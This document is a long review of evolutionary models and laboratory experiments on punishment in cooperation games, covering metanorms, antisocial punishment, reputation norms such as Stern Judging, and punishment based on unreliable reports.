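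### Who punishes the people who don't punish the lenient?

In Axelrod's model, a single trait determines how readily an agent punishes both defectors and those who fail to punish them, so no agent can do one without the other. The model avoids an endless regress of free-riding at higher and higher levels only because it assumes this link.

Sobkowicz separated the traits in a population of 2,000 agents. Only the first agent to notice a violation punishes it, so penalties don't pile up as they do in Axelrod's game. When every agent could observe every other, the readiness to punish leniency fell to zero in all simulations because it reduced an agent's payoff without bringing any benefit. Agents still punished violators if the penalty for leniency was larger than the payoff lost by keeping watch, because a single mutant in such a population can penalise everybody. A real community would rarely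 have one member who can watch thousands of people.

Sobkowicz also connected the agents in networks, with roughly 5 to 20 neighbours each. The shape of the network made little difference, but the number of neighbours mattered a great deal. If each of *N* neighbours catches a violation with probability *v*, and the penalty is *P*, the expected penalty is

*P*(1 − (1 − *v*)^*N*).

With a penalty of 20 and a 20% chance per neighbour, the expected penalty is about 13.4 with five neighbours and 19.8 with twenty. A violation that gains 15 therefore yields a net gain only in the smaller neighbourhood. Pockets of norm-breakers persisted in Sobkowicz's networks even where the penalty was well above the gain.

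These agents can't wrongly accuse anyone of breaking the norm, but they can penalise a neighbour for leniency without good cause, since the neighbour may have held back only because someone else punished first. Sobkowicz avoids this problem by having agents in effect punish a character trait, so that the risk of a penalty depends on how unvengeful the neighbour is, whether or not it has let any particular violation go.

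In another version, Sobkowicz dropped the penalty for leniency and gave punishers a share of the fine as a bounty. Unless the share was very small, vengefulness and norm-breaking rose together. The most successful agents broke the norm themselves and collected bounties for punishing others who did the same.

### A rule that can stabilise anything

*Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups* (Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, 1992) shows that punishment can allow any behavior to evolve, not only cooperation. This is the paper's most important result for second-order sanctions.

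The paper also covers punishment when those who fail to punish face no penalty. According to Henrich and Boyd's (2001) summary of that part, punishment can spread at first if punishers gain more than they lose by punishing, but only to a modest share of the population.

The result changes when members follow what Boyd and Richerson call a moralistic strategy. Its instructions are to do X, to punish anyone who doesn't do X, and to punish anyone who fails to punish. Suppose that doing X costs a member *x*, that punishing one person costs *k*, and that each punishment costs its target *p*. In a group of *n* members who all follow the strategy, someone who stops doing X saves *x* and loses (*n* − 1)*p*. Someone who does X but ignores another member's violation saves *k* and loses up to (*n* − 2)*p*, if the violator doesn't join in. Neither change pays if

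(*n* − 1)*p* > *x* and (*n* − 2)*p* > *k*.

Neither condition includes X's effect on the group. Whether X benefits or harms everyone, it affects those who do it and those who shirk it alike, so this effect doesn't help either outcompete the other.

For example, suppose that 20 households follow a rule that each must burn part of its harvest every year. Burning lowers a household's payoff by 3, and the smoke lowers the payoff of each other household by 1. Each household therefore loses 22 a year and would be better off without the rule. But with Axelrod's penalty of 9, a household that refuses to burn saves 3 and loses 171. A neighbour who thinks the rule is absurd and declines to punish the refusal saves 2 and can lose 162. The penalty for not punishing applies equally to reformers and shirkers, so it deters the people most likely to correct the rule.

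X could even be "contribute nothing to the common pot". Members would then punish contributors, which an experimenter would call antisocial punishment, although it would be correct enforcement under the group's own rule. The argument assumes that members know who did X, so it doesn't cover mistakes about guilt. It concerns a different failure, in which everyone accurately applies a bad classification scheme, and this can happen even when wrongful punishment is rare.

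This does not explain how a rule becomes established. A few moralists in a population that ignores X would have to punish almost everybody, lowering their own payoffs. Many rules can pass the test, and which one a group adopts depends on its history. Researchers have since rebuilt the model with language models as the players.

### Punishing only when others will join in

Boyd, Gintis and Bowles (2010), in *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare*, look for a way to get punishment started. In their model, each punisher first gives up some of its payoff to signal that it is willing to punish. It then contributes and punishes only if enough others have signalled too. Signalling reduces an agent's payoff enough that it does not benefit from signalling and then backing out. If too few signal, the punishers do neither and lose only the payoff they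 gave up to signal.

Each punisher also loses less when more people punish, because a target who faces several people is less likely to hit back. For each target, a punisher loses *k*/*m*², where *m* is the number of punishers and *k* is 1.5 times what a member gives up by contributing. A lone punisher in a group of 18 would lose the equivalent of 1.5 contributions for each of 17 targets, or 25.5 in all. If there are six punishers, each loses about 0.04 contributions for each of 12 targets, or half a contribution in all.

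Nobody in this model punishes those who fail to punish. The incentive to punish comes from groups with just enough punishers. If each punisher acts only when five others will too, and the group has six, any one who drops out ends both the punishing and the cooperation, so continuing to punish can benefit the punisher. In a group with ten punishers, one could drop out and lose nothing. Selection therefore leads to a stable mixture of punishers and non-punishers, and groups in such a population do better on average than those in a population without punishers.

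The title's claim that punishers can spread when rare holds only if group members are somewhat related, so that one punisher is likely to meet others. If groups form at random, a rare punisher will usually be the only one in its group, and will lose fitness by signalling and gain nothing in return. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles consider the necessary relatedness consistent with genetic data from hunter-gatherers. If the total fitness lost to punishing didn't fall as more punishers took part, they would have to be much more common before selection favoured them. In Sobkowicz's networks, norm-breaking became advantageous at lower levels of temptation when he required several neighbours to act together, because willing partners were hard to find in a neighbourhood of about five.

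Punishers in the coordinated model always know who failed to contribute. Members fail to contribute 10% of the time even when they expect punishment, either by accident or because contributing is unusually burdensome for them, and punishers treat both cases alike. The model's quorum requires enough members who are willing to punish, not enough who saw the offence, so it doesn't by itself guard against wrongful punishment. In a real group, a quorum would screen out errors only if members formed their opinions independently. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles describe people coordinating punishment through gossip, which can spread one person's mistake to the whole quorum.

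### Concentrating punishment where most people comply

Punishers can also give up less by choosing where to punish. In *Context-sensitive norm enforcement reduces sanctioning costs in spatial public goods games*, Lee, Cleveland and Szolnoki (2025) place agents on a grid, where each plays in five overlapping groups of five. Some agents free-ride, some contribute without punishing, and some contribute and impose a fixed fine on every free rider. A fourth type, the targeting punisher, doubles both the fine and the payoff it gives up to impose it in groups where at least half the members contribute. Agents tend to copy neighbours who earn more.

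Suppose each contribution is 1, the game multiplies the pot by 2.5, and a punisher spends 0.4 per target to impose a fine of 0.5. In a group with one targeting punisher, two plain contributors and two free riders, each plain contributor earns 0.5 and each free rider earns 1.5 before punishment. An ordinary fine leaves each free rider with 1, still more than a plain contributor earns. A doubled fine leaves each with 0.5, the same as a plain contributor. In a group with one punisher and four free riders, doubling the fine would lower each free rider's payoff from 0 to −0.5, but the punisher's would fall from −2.1 to −3.7. The free riders would still be far ahead, and neighbours would be more likely to copy them.

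Lee and colleagues compare this with the reverse rule, under which the fourth type doubles the fine where contributors are in the minority. At a punishing cost of 0.4, free riders lose dominance at a fine of about 0.46 if punishers escalate among contributors, and about 0.54 if they escalate among free riders. Punishers who escalate among contributors form a barrier along the edges of cooperative areas, and each neighbour they convert makes the next group more cooperative. Under the reverse rule, punishers incur high costs in the middle of free-riding areas and die out.

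The difference is about 15%, which Lee and colleagues present as a saving over uniform enforcement. But both thresholds come from populations that include fixed-fine punishers alongside one of the escalating types. A direct test would use a population with fixed-fine punishers alone. The thresholds also measure the size of the fine, not the total that punishers spend. Part of the gap depends on how the simulation starts. When agents with the same strategy began in blocks, the threshold for the reverse rule fell to about 0.51. Targeting also has limits. With the pot multiplied by 2.5, free riders took over under both rules once the punishing cost passed about 0.7.

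The punishers on this grid fine every free rider in their group and nobody else, and the advice to escalate among contributors depends on that accuracy. If they relied on the single detector described earlier, a flagged person would be guilty with a probability of 0.97 where four in five people free-ride, and 0.69 where one in five do. Targeting punishers would then double their fines where almost a third of the people they punished were innocent.

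## Evolutionary models of punishing the wrong people

In Axelrod's metanorms game, agents can punish only those who broke the norm or ignored a violation. According to *Punishment can promote defection in group-structured populations* (2012), earlier models that supported punishment as a source of cooperation let agents punish only defectors. *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* likewise describes the standard game as one in which players can pay to fine group members who did not contribute, but not those who did. When researchers removed this restriction, punishment often stopped supporting cooperation, even though the restriction seems harmless because paying to hurt people who are helping you looks pointless.

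### Letting agents punish contributors

Much of this work uses the optional public goods game, in which players can stay out and receive a small fixed payoff. Players who stay out are called loners. *Via Freedom to Coercion* (Hauert, Traulsen and colleagues, 2007) used this option to explain how punishment of free riders could become established. *Reputation and Punishment sustain cooperation in the Optional Public Goods Game* (Podder, Righi and Pancotto, 2021) simulated the game with groups of five, contributions multiplied by 3 and a payoff of 1 for loners. Punishing reduces the punisher's payoff by 1 and the target's by 2. The table shows what each player earns if a contribution is 1.

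| Group | Contributor | Free rider | Loner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five contributors | 2 | | |
| Four contributors, one free rider | 1.4 | 2.4 | |
| Five free riders | | 0 | |
| Two contributors, three loners | 2 | | 1 |
| Two contributors, three loners who punish them | −4 | | −1 |

Without punishment, the population moves in a cycle. Free riders displace contributors, and then loners, who stay out, displace free riders. Once most agents are loners, two contributors who meet earn more than the loners around them, so contributors spread again. If contributors can punish free riders, they can last longer at this point in the cycle.

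Rand and Nowak (2011), in *The evolution of anti-social punishment in optional public goods games*, gave agents the full set of punishment strategies. Podder and colleagues' version has 24 strategies, because an agent chooses one of three actions and can punish or spare each of the three types. Each type does well to punish whichever type is about to displace it. Contributors punish free riders, free riders punish loners, and loners punish contributors. In the last row of the table, loners lose 2 each by punishing, but contributors lose 6 each, so agents that copy higher earners will stay out. Once the contributors have gone, being ready to punish them no longer lowers an agent's payoff, so selection does not remove it.

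Rand and Nowak found that punishment no longer increased cooperation, and that selection favoured substantial antisocial punishment across a wide range of settings. They conclude that punishment is mostly a way for agents to protect themselves against potential competitors. When Podder and colleagues repeated the simulation, contributors and free riders were both rarer than in the game without punishment, and loners were more common. Antisocial punishment can also stop the first few cooperators from spreading among defectors on a grid, where agents interact only with their neighbours.

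Julián García and Arne Traulsen replied in 2012 that the result depends on how the model treats loners. According to Podder and colleagues' summary, if nobody can punish loners, contributors who punish free riders prevail even when antisocial punishment is possible. Free riders then cannot punish the loners who displace them. Whether it is realistic to assume that loners can't be punished depends on the case. A household that skips a village project still lives among the villagers and can quarrel with them, but the members of an alliance may have no way to punish a firm that never joined.

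*Evolution of coordinated punishment to enforce cooperation from an unbiased strategy space* (García and Traulsen, 2019) included all possible strategies in a public goods game with punishment. Coordinated punishment could emerge from individual interactions, but antisocial and opportunistic behaviour limited its stability. Coordinated groups of antisocial punishers could also undermine cooperation. The usefulness of the quorum of punishers that Boyd, Gintis and Bowles describe therefore depends on the strategy its members share.

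*The social benefits of “anti-social” punishment* argues that punishing cooperators can help sustain cooperation when conditional cooperators punish people who cooperate unconditionally. One plausible reason is that unconditional cooperators also help free riders, which allows free riding to persist. To decide whether such punishment is antisocial, an observer would need to know whom the target had been helping.

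### Judging an act by its target

In reputation models, observers have this information. As in Zhang and colleagues' online community, an agent can give up *c* so that another receives *b*, and agents punish by refusing to help. The agent that decides whether to help is called the donor. Pairs meet at random and rarely meet again, so the donor has a reason to help only because later donors will know its reputation.

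*Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase, 2025) divides a norm of this kind into two rules. The action rule specifies whether a donor should help, given both agents' reputations. The assessment rule then assigns the donor a new reputation, so it is the classification scheme. The table compares the assessment rules of three well-known norms. Under all three, donors should help good recipients and refuse bad ones.

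| What the donor did | Image Scoring | Simple Standing | Stern Judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helped a good recipient | Good | Good | Good |
| Refused a good recipient | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Refused a bad recipient | Bad | Good | Good |
| Helped a bad recipient | Good | Good | Bad |

Under Image Scoring, a donor's standing depends only on whether it helps, so it loses standing even by refusing a recipient who deserves punishment. Under Simple Standing and Stern Judging, a good donor can justifiably punish a bad recipient by refusing to help, and stay good. A donor that refuses a good recipient loses standing, which works as a penalty for wrongful punishment. The penalty is the same whether the donor was selfish or mistook the recipient for a violator. Under Stern Judging, a donor also loses standing by helping a bad recipient, which penalizes failure to punish.

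Simple Standing and Stern Judging belong to the "leading eight", a set of norms that Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa identified in the 2000s. When mistakes are rare, these norms keep nearly everyone cooperating, and a rare agent that acts differently earns less than the others. All eight allow justified punishment, penalise donors that refuse to help good recipients, and let a bad agent regain its standing by helping a good one. Four of them also penalise a good donor for helping a bad recipient, while the other four are lenient about this.

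### One mistake, followed through several rounds

Suppose Ana helps Ben, who is good, but the community mistakenly records a refusal. Everyone now considers Ana bad. In the next round, Cleo meets Ana and refuses to help her. Under Simple Standing or Stern Judging, Cleo stays good. Ana then helps Dev, who is good, and becomes good again. The mistake deprived Ana of Cleo's help but did not harm anyone else's reputation.

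Under Image Scoring, Cleo gets a bad reputation for refusing to help Ana. The next donor to meet Cleo refuses to help her and gets a bad reputation too. In *Social norms in indirect reciprocity with ternary reputations*, Murase, Kim and Baek (2022) explain that Image Scoring cannot sustain stable cooperation because punishers lose their own good reputations, which makes bad reputations too common.

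This example assumes that the whole community makes the same mistake. Suppose instead that only Eli mistakenly thinks he saw Ana refuse, and that Cleo then helps Ana. Under Stern Judging, Eli considers Cleo bad for helping a bad person, and if Dev helps Cleo, Eli considers Dev bad too. Under Simple Standing, Eli has no objection to either of them. Under both norms, Eli risks his own reputation if he refuses Ana to punish her for the supposed violation, because everyone else sees him refuse a good person.

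Lee, Murase and Baek (2022), in *A second-order stability analysis for the continuous model of indirect reciprocity*, worked out which of the leading eight recover from such disagreements. In their version, reputations and donations can take any value from 0 to 1. Let *u* be the average amount by which agents' opinions of one another fall short of 1, and let *q* be the chance that an observer sees an act. While *u* is small, it changes at a rate of about

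*qu* under Stern Judging and −*qu*² under Simple Standing.

Each new observation removes the error in the old opinion it replaces, but it also adds new error, because donors give less to recipients they wrongly think badly of, and observers then lower their opinion of the donors. Under Simple Standing, these two effects almost cancel. Error still falls slightly, because an observer sometimes shares the donor's low opinion of the recipient and excuses the donor. Under Stern Judging, observers also lower their opinion of donors who help people the observers wrongly think badly of. This penalty for not punishing adds further error and makes disagreement grow.

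If opinions start on average 0.05 below perfect, the error halves under Simple Standing after an observer has seen each agent act about 20 times, but doubles under Stern Judging after about one observation of each agent.

Lee, Murase and Baek checked their analysis by simulating 50 agents. The four leading-eight norms that penalise good donors for helping bad recipients all made small disagreements worse. Of the other four, Simple Standing clearly recovered, as did a variant that also tells bad agents to help one another. A third recovered extremely slowly, and the fourth got stuck with some disagreement, as did Image Scoring.

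Even Simple Standing gives only weak protection if mistakes keep happening. If observers see every act and new mistakes lower the average opinion by 0.0001 per round, the average settles about 0.01 below perfect, which is 100 times the drop from one round's mistakes. The analysis also covers only small departures from full agreement, so it does not apply to communities that are already divided.

### Punishing agents that followed the norm

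Under the leading eight, an agent that follows the norm stays good unless someone makes a mistake. Murase, Kim and Baek showed that a norm can be stable even if some agents lose their reputation for punishing as it prescribes. They gave agents three possible reputations (good, neutral and bad) and searched more than 33 billion norms. About two million of these kept cooperation high and resisted agents that acted differently, whether help was worth 1.1 times or 10 times what the donor gave up. In about 28% of those two million, at least some agents lost their reputation for prescribed punishment.

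One of these norms produces what Murase, Kim and Baek call unfair punishment. Suppose Ana, who is good, meets Ben, who is bad. She refuses to help him, as the norm requires, and becomes neutral. Cleo, who is good, then meets Ana, refuses to help her, as the norm also requires, and stays good. Ana loses help because she followed the norm. She becomes good again if she refuses to help the next good agent she meets.

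Helping Ben would not have spared Ana this treatment. Meeting him makes her neutral under the norm whether or not she helps, so helping would only have added to her losses. When she next meets a good agent, she also gains by refusing to help, because refusing saves her the donation and restores her reputation. No change in her behaviour would raise her payoff, so the norm is stable.

The community loses little, because bad agents are rare. When donors accidentally fail to help once in 1,000 times and the community assigns a wrong reputation just as often, about 0.15% of agents are bad, 0.2% are neutral, and donors help in 99.45% of meetings. This norm would be impossible with only two reputations, because punishers would have to become bad, and so would those who punished them, as happens under Image Scoring.

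This result depends on agents meeting at random. If Ana could choose her partners, she would avoid Ben, and he would escape punishment. In a real group that treated its punishers this way, people might therefore stop confronting violators, even though the norm is stable in the model.

### How much error a norm can withstand

Glynatsi and colleagues calculated exactly when a norm with two reputations is stable, without assuming that mistakes are rare. The answer depends on how much a good reputation is worth in the long run. Under Simple Standing and Stern Judging, it is worth exactly *b*. An agent is equally likely to be the donor or the recipient in each round, so it has one chance, on average, to be helped before it next acts as a donor and earns a new reputation. A good agent gets help then and a bad one doesn't.

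Their model has three kinds of error. The community assigns the opposite of the correct reputation with probability *μ*, a donor that intends to help fails with probability *η*, and the community mistakes a refusal for help with probability *ε*. Both norms are stable if

*b*(1 − 2*μ*)(1 − *η*)(1 − *ε*) > *c*.

If each error has a probability of 10%, both Simple Standing and Stern Judging can sustain help worth 10 to the recipient as long as the donor loses no more than 6.48. Stern Judging's added penalty for leniency therefore doesn't allow the group to sustain more burdensome help. It does make deviants fall further behind than they do under Simple Standing, averaged over all the other ways an agent could act.

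Of the leading eight norms, one called Staying is stable over the widest range of errors. Under Staying, a bad agent that meets another bad agent remains bad whatever it does. Bad reputations therefore last longer, including for agents that became bad by mistake. This makes a good reputation more valuable.

A stable norm can punish many innocent agents, because its stability depends on how much an act changes a donor's chance of a good reputation. For example, suppose that donors who follow the norm get a good reputation only half the time, and all other donors get a bad one. If helping gives the recipient 10 and takes 4 from the donor, following the norm still benefits the donor, because it raises the donor's expected future payoff by 5. But half of the population has a bad reputation at any moment, even though everyone follows the norm perfectly. Glynatsi and colleagues note more generally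 that stable norms can produce widely different levels of cooperation.

So far, agents have punished by keeping their help to themselves, which costs them nothing. Glynatsi and colleagues also consider norms under which donors harm bad recipients, lowering their own payoff by *α* and the recipient's by *β*. If errors are very rare, a norm of helping good recipients and punishing bad ones can be stable when

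*b* + *β* is greater than both *c* and *α*.

A good reputation is now worth *b* + *β*, since bad agents lose the help and suffer the punishment. But under the norm, a donor must lose its good reputation if it refuses to help a bad recipient and doesn't punish it. Otherwise donors would just refuse to help and save *α* by not punishing.

The norm needs an explicit penalty for punishing good recipients only if punishing lowers the donor's payoff less than helping does. Otherwise, the donor already does better by helping. But agents in this model have no other motive for wrongful punishment. Because the population is infinitely large, an agent gains nothing by weakening a single rival, whereas the loners in Rand and Nowak's game could. The stability condition leaves out such rivalry, so it probably underestimates how much protection innocent agents need.

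Costly punishment can make cooperation stable without making it worthwhile. Suppose help is worth 10, punishing lowers the punisher's payoff by 2 and the target's by 5, and the only error is that the community assigns the wrong reputation 10% of the time. The table shows the two agents' average combined gain per meeting.

| Cost of helping | Norm of refusing bad recipients | Norm of punishing bad recipients |
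|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| 9 | 0, because nobody helps | 0.2 |
| 9.5 | 0, because nobody helps | −0.25 |

When helping costs 5, refusal is enough to give donors a reason to help, and costly punishment only adds to the losses of agents the community has misjudged. When helping costs more than 8, refusal is no longer enough, but the punishing norm survives. That norm makes the group better off only up to a cost of about 9.2, above which the losses from punishing misjudged agents exceed the gains from helping. Ohtsuki, Iwasa and Nowak (2009) had earlier concluded in *Indirect reciprocity provides a narrow margin of efficiency for costly punishment* that such punishment is efficient only in a narrow range.

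### Adding reputation to the optional game

Podder and colleagues tested whether reputation could restore cooperation in Rand and Nowak's optional game. Contributors always received a good reputation, and the researchers varied the norm that determined everyone else's reputation. Agents could base their choice on the average reputation of the others in their group, for example by contributing if it was good and staying out otherwise. Combined with the punishment options, this gave 88 strategies. The researchers ran each version 100 times with 1,000 agents.

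In the game without reputation or punishment, agents contributed about 20% of the time. A norm that judged free riders more harshly than loners raised this to about 40%. When agents could also punish anyone, contributing became the most common action. Most agents then didn't punish, and a few punished free riders or loners. Almost none punished contributors, and strategies that did never survived for long.

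Whether cooperation rose depended on how the norm judged loners. Cooperation also rose, though by less, when the norm judged loners and free riders equally, but it failed when loners had the worst reputation. Contributors can protect themselves from exploitation by staying out, but if the norm makes loners look worse than free riders, agents cannot recognise the groups in which they are likely to be exploited.

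Reputations in this game depend only on whether an agent contributed, free-rode or stayed out. An agent that punishes every contributor keeps a good reputation as long as it contributes, so the model has no second-order sanction. Damage to their reputations therefore doesn't explain why antisocial punishers disappear. Podder and colleagues explain that antisocial punishment can keep out ordinary contributors but not the new strategies that adjust to their group. Agents with these strategies contribute mainly where others have good reputations, and probably meet few antisocial punishers there.

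Mutation constantly creates new punishers, but they usually become non-punishers as agents copy higher earners. When Podder and colleagues lowered the mutation rate, cooperation fell, so even these few punishers seem to help keep free riders in check. Because agents in this model never misperceive an act, the near absence of antisocial punishment shows that deliberate punishment of contributors can die out, but not that the group would avoid punishing innocent agents by mistake.

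### Where the assessment rule comes from

In most of these models, the researchers choose the assessment rule and the whole population shares it. A mutant in Glynatsi and colleagues' model can change its actions but not the way it judges others, because rare agents have no influence on how the community assigns reputations. Stability then means that agents gain by obeying an established rule, which doesn't explain how they came to agree on it. A population in which nobody helps is also stable.

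Kessinger, Tarnita and Plotkin (2022), in *Evolution of social norms for moral judgment*, model competition between assessment norms. They divide the population into groups, which can use different norms. Members of a group gossip among themselves and share the same opinion of any given agent. Agents tend to move to the group with higher earnings, and with two groups, one usually takes over the whole population. Stern Judging competed best of the four norms they compared, and could take over even when it started in the minority.

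This success does not show that Stern Judging makes fewer mistakes. When the two groups are the same size, the first has the advantage if

(*b* − *c*)(*g*₁₁ − *g*₂₂) + (*b* + *c*)(*g*₁₂ − *g*₂₁) > 0,

where *g*₁₂ is the share of group 1 that group 2 considers good, and the other terms follow the same pattern. If help is worth 2 and costs 1, opinions across groups count three times as much as opinions within them. Suppose that group 1 considers 80% of its own members good, while group 2 considers 90% of its own members good. Group 1 still wins if group 2 thinks well of 70% of group 1 but group 1 thinks well of only 60% of group 2. Its members receive more help from outsiders than they give, and this outweighs their poorer cooperation with one another. A norm can therefore spread by judging outsiders harshly, whether or not they deserve it.

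Shared gossip also protects Stern Judging from the disagreements that Lee, Murase and Baek studied, because all members of a group make the same mistakes. When Kessinger and colleagues kept agents in fixed groups, dividing the population tended to reduce cooperation, even if every group used the same norm. Cooperation fell rapidly as the number of groups increased, but it fell less when agents dealt mainly with members of their own group.

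## Experiments with human groups

Some agents in the evolutionary models gained by punishing contributors, because this held back their rivals. People also punish contributors in laboratory experiments, out of anger, spite or confusion. In most of these experiments, small groups of students play the public goods game for real money. They sit at separate computers and usually can't find out who punished them.

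### Punishing people who contributed more

Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran the 20-token game described earlier with 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities. Groups of four played ten rounds without punishment and ten with it. In the rounds with punishment, a player could spend tokens to deduct three times as many from another group member.

Herrmann and colleagues call punishment antisocial if the target contributed at least as much as the punisher. Players did this in every city, but to very different degrees. It was rare in Boston, while in some other cities people punished such targets as harshly as they punished free riders. The severity of punishment for free riders varied much less. The table shows six of the cities, ordered from least to most antisocial punishment.

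| City | Average contribution without punishment | Average contribution with punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |

Punishment raised contributions in 11 of the 16 cities and had no clear effect in the other five. The cities with more antisocial punishment had lower contributions, with a rank correlation of −0.90. In those cities, free riders also responded less to punishment. One explanation that Herrmann and colleagues offer is that free riders have little reason to contribute more if contributors are punished too, because the difference between the two groups' punishment rates is then too small.

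The correlation doesn't prove that antisocial punishment reduced cooperation. Cities with low contributions in the first round, before any punishment, later had more antisocial punishment, so low cooperation might have caused the punishment. A later experiment, in *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority*, varied the share of cooperators in a two-person game. More cooperation led to more antisocial punishment, contrary to this explanation. A third factor could also explain both low cooperation and antisocial punishment. Antisocial punishment was milder in countries with a stronger rule of law, and in countries where people disapproved more of tax evasion and fare dodging.

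*Antisocial punishment in two social dilemmas* (Fatas and Mateu, 2015) found the same harm to cooperation in Southern Europe in the standard game. But when the smallest contribution determined what everyone received, players punished less, and punishment raised contributions substantially. The harm therefore depends on how contributions determine payoffs as well as on culture.

Herrmann and colleagues define antisocial punishment broadly. If two people each contribute 5 of their 20 tokens and one punishes the other, this counts as antisocial, although the punisher may only want both to contribute more. *On Perverse and Second-Order Punishment in Public Goods Experiments with Decentralized Sanctioning* (Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman, 2004) uses a stricter measure, which counts punishment as perverse only if it falls on the group's highest contributor. In two earlier American experiments,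 about 18% of all punishment was perverse. In an experiment by Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter, the share was 32% when groups stayed together and 8.5% when the researchers reshuffled them every round. Targets of perverse punishment tended to contribute less in the next round.

### Punishing on unreliable reports

The players in these games knew exactly what the others had contributed, so they didn't punish contributors because of false information. Grechenig, Nicklisch and Thöni added this source of error in *Punishment Despite Reasonable Doubt*, an experiment with 192 people in Bonn. The game was almost the same as Herrmann and colleagues', but players saw only reports of each other's contributions. Depending on the version, the reports were accurate 100%, 90% or 50% of the time, and all players knew how reliable they were. An inaccurate report showed some other number at random, and different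 members could see different reports about the same person.

In Grechenig and colleagues' experiment, subjects punished twice as often with the worst reports as with perfect ones. The experimenters had expected them to punish less as their evidence got worse, as an agent that follows the earlier threshold should.

| | Always accurate | 90% accurate | 50% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of opportunities in which players punished | 12.8% | 17.5% | 25.2% |
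| Average spent on each punishment | 2.20 | 2.07 | 1.84 |
| Average contribution, out of 20 | 16.8 | 16.4 | 11.3 |
| Share of the possible gain achieved, rounds 6–10 | 69% | 44% | 8% |

The possible gain is how much more players earn if everyone contributes everything than if nobody contributes. When reports were 50% accurate and players could not punish, they contributed only 8.8 tokens on average but still achieved 34% of this gain in the later rounds. Punishment therefore left players worse off at this level of accuracy. With 90% accuracy, contributions stayed high, but groups still lost much of the benefit to punishment.

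Inaccurate reports create more apparent free riders, so these figures don't mean that doubt makes people more eager to punish. Someone who contributes all 20 tokens can only look worse when a report is wrong. If each report is 50% accurate, there is an 87.5% chance that at least one of the other three members sees a number below 20. At 90% accuracy, the chance is 27%. When Grechenig and colleagues accounted for the reported contributions, the average difference in punishment between the versions disappeared. Doubt led players to punish very low reported contributions more mildly. But they punished small shortfalls more readily when reports were only 50% accurate, and many of those shortfalls weren't real.

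Each point of punishment reduced the next contribution by about half a token among people who had contributed at least the group average, and raised it by about 0.7 tokens among those who had contributed less. Neither response differed clearly with the accuracy of the reports, even though contributors in the less accurate versions had good reason to think that the punisher had made an honest mistake.

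Ambrus and Greiner (2011), in *Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment*, studied false accusations alone, in a much longer game. Their 339 students in Sydney played 50 rounds in groups of three. Each player either kept 20 tokens or contributed all of them, and each contribution gave every member 10 tokens. In the versions with errors, the public record showed 10% of contributors as having contributed nothing, but it never showed a non-contributor as a contributor. Regular punishment took three tokens from the target for each token spent, and strong punishment took six.

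| | Contribution, accurate records | Contribution, 10% false records | Earnings, accurate records | Earnings, 10% false records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No punishment | 5.6 | 4.0 | 22.8 | 22.0 |
| Regular punishment | 12.4 | 9.6 | 23.7 | 19.1 |
| Strong punishment | 17.6 | 16.0 | 25.5 | 23.5 |

With false records, regular punishment more than doubled contributions but reduced earnings. The reduction was statistically significant in a regression but not in a simpler comparison of group averages. Earnings under regular punishment levelled off in the second half of the game, so a longer game would probably not have made up the loss. Under strong punishment, earnings were about the same as in the game without punishment.

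The expected penalties help explain why regular punishment did so badly. A player gained 10 tokens by keeping the 20 tokens instead of contributing them. On average, regular punishment took up to 6.7 tokens from a player who kept them, but it also took about 1.8 from a player who contributed, partly because of false records. The difference of 4.9 offsets only about half of the gain. Under strong punishment, the average penalties were 10 and 2.4, a difference of 7.6. This is still less than 10, so fear of punishment in the current round can't be the only reason most players contributed. They may also have expected others to stop contributing if they stopped themselves. And since the averages include groups that had given up on cooperation, free riders in cooperative groups may have faced larger penalties.

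As in the earlier detector example, evidence of refusal was less reliable in groups that contributed more. With strong punishment and false records, players contributed about 80% of the time. Out of 100 decisions, the record would on average correctly show 20 refusals and wrongly show 8 contributions as refusals, so 29% of the recorded refusals would be false. If everyone contributed, every recorded refusal would be false.

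Third parties may give more weight to the evidence than the people involved do. In Baumann and Friehe, *Proof beyond a reasonable doubt*, third parties decided whether to punish someone who might have taken from another person. The quality of the evidence affected how often they punished, but the size of the sanction and the amount of harm did not. Third parties who disliked harming innocent people should have demanded more certainty before imposing a larger sanction.

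Other experiments changed who decided on punishment. In *Democratic Punishment in Public Good Games with Perfect and Imperfect Observability* (Ambrus and Greiner, 2015), groups punished by majority vote. Cooperation and earnings were higher than with individual punishment, whether or not players observed contributions accurately. This was mostly because voting reduced antisocial punishment. But a vote, like a quorum of punishers, gives little protection against a false record that everyone believes. *Monopolizing sanctioning power under noise eliminates perverse punishment* (Fischer et al., 2016) let only one group member punish. Perverse punishment disappeared, but cooperation did not increase.

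### When the target can hit back

Most experiments protect punishers by hiding their identity. *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games* (Nikiforakis, 2008) instead allowed targets to punish back. Cooperators became less willing to punish free riders, cooperation broke down, and groups earned less than with no punishment. An earlier version, *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games* (Nikiforakis, 2004), reports that cooperation declined both in fixed groups and when players met strangers.

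Unlike a fair fine for wrongful punishment, retaliation can also follow deserved punishment, because free riders retaliate too. It therefore makes all punishment riskier for the punisher. An agent that is certain of a target's guilt has no reason to fear such a fine, but may still choose not to punish if the target is likely to retaliate.

Counter-punishment doesn't always reduce cooperation. In *Counter-Punishment, Communication, and Cooperation among Partners*, players had fixed identities and could counter-punish, yet they cooperated no less than players in previous experiments without counter-punishment. Groups that could communicate contributed and earned more, whether or not they could counter-punish. The comparison across separate experiments is weaker evidence than a direct test, but it suggests Nikiforakis's result may not apply to groups whose members can talk through their disputes.

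### Revenge or a defence of the innocent

A contributor who is punished undeservedly and punishes the punisher in return may want to protect innocent people, get revenge, or both. Researchers can separate these motives only if they know whom the original punisher targeted and how people behave when they have not been wronged themselves.

Revenge explains some punishment of contributors. Herrmann and colleagues found that people punished more antisocially after receiving more punishment in the previous round. The effect was clear in seven cities and weaker or absent in the others. In the two American experiments that Cinyabuguma and colleagues reanalysed, people who had just received punishment imposed 70% or more of the perverse punishment. They couldn't know who had punished them, so they probably guessed that it was a high contributor.

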